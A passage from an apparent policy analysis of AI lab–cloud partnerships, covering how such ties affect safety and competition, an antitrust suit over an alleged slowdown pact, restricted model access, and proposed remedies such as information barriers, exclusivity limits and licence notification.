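Partners can also make a lab more careful. A cloud firm that resells a model risks its reputation and its customers' trust if the model causes harm, so it has reason to ask for testing and good security. Long contracts give a lab some certainty about its computing supply, so it can more easily plan safety research that won't produce results for years. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI led to a joint safety board, but also to the test in India that bypassed it.

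Contracts could directly affect a model's behaviour, which worried Holyoak. A partner might refuse to sell a lab's model unless the lab blocks certain answers. Her concern was political censorship, but a partner could use the same kind of term to require protection against cyberattacks. Whether this would weaken a lab's independence or improve its discipline depends on what the term requires. It is unconfirmed whether any partner has asked a lab to weaken a safety commitment.

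More competition can also work against safety, because labs that fear losing customers have reason to move fast. Some would like to slow down together, and according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them do so. The administration called the request "moat-digging", which implies that the companies wanted to protect their lead.

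In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Google is both Anthropic's competitor and one of its largest shareholders. A tie like this could help two companies agree on a pause for the same reason that it could help them agree on prices. People who want less coordination between labs and people who want a joint slowdown therefore want different things from such ties.

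Safety can also conflict with equal treatment of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 widely but restricted another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users. Besanson treats such restrictions as a possible way to favour partners, because other customers can't buy the better model at any price. Anthropic could also have a good safety reason to limit access. A regulator would need to know how Anthropic chose the users before deciding which explanation was right.

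### Proposed remedies

An *information barrier* would stop a cloud firm's sales and investment staff from passing a lab's secrets to colleagues who build competing models. The FTC's technology staff left open the question of how cloud firms share information between these teams. A barrier would be most useful for resale data, since the people planning data centres could still see a lab's forecasts. It would do little about technical knowledge that a licence gives directly to the model builders, or about senior executives who oversee every team. An outside auditor would have to check the barrier, because a lab can't see what happens inside its partner.

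Making companies disclose their contracts would help regulators and smaller labs. According to Cen and colleagues, press accounts of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026 ranged from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive said the larger sum was "never a commitment". But if companies published their contracts in full, cloud firms could see what their competitors charge and might find it easier to keep prices high. Companies could instead publish the terms that affect control, such as exclusivity, consultation rights and end dates, and show prices only to regulators.

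Limits on exclusivity would address lock-in more directly. A complete ban could discourage early investment, since a partner that funds an unproven lab may want a period without competitors. A time limit would preserve some of that reward. If regulators had capped exclusive licences at three years, Microsoft's exclusive rights to GPT-3 would have ended in 2023 instead of 2026. The rule would also have to cover very large minimum payments, which can keep a lab with its partner even if its contract lets it buy elsewhere.

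Besanson proposes conduct rules that would require a supplier to give competitors the same quality of service as its own products, explain how its assistants choose between models, offer fair terms to everyone and justify any restricted tier. Besanson estimates the benefit at tens of billions of dollars a year but calls the figure illustrative. Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit suggests that such rules may achieve little. Google made promises to the European Commission lasting at least ten years, but Blankertz and colleagues argue that these promises did nothing to keep Fitbit competitive and mattered less as its users left. Rules written around today's AI products could become outdated much faster.

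A ban on observer seats between competitors would change little, though it would be simple to enforce and would not burden companies much. OpenAI has had no observers since 2024, and a partner can get similar information through a licence or regular meetings. Companies could also avoid the ban by giving the observer another title. When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025, it received a seat on the lab's advisory Strategic Committee. ASML doesn't compete with Mistral, so a well-designed ban would allow that seat, but it would need to cover the same arrangement between two model developers.

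The law could also require companies to notify authorities of important licences. The EU already requires the largest digital platforms to report every merger, however small. Blankertz and colleagues consider this inadequate, because the Commission learns of the deal but doesn't have to review it. Even so, early notice would let an authority examine a licence-and-hire deal before the lab's staff move, while the team can still be kept together. The duty would have to exclude routine resale, or regulators would receive thousands of notices about models in cloud catalogues. It could be limited to licences that include a model's weights or training methods, or that come with shares or an offer to hire the lab's staff.
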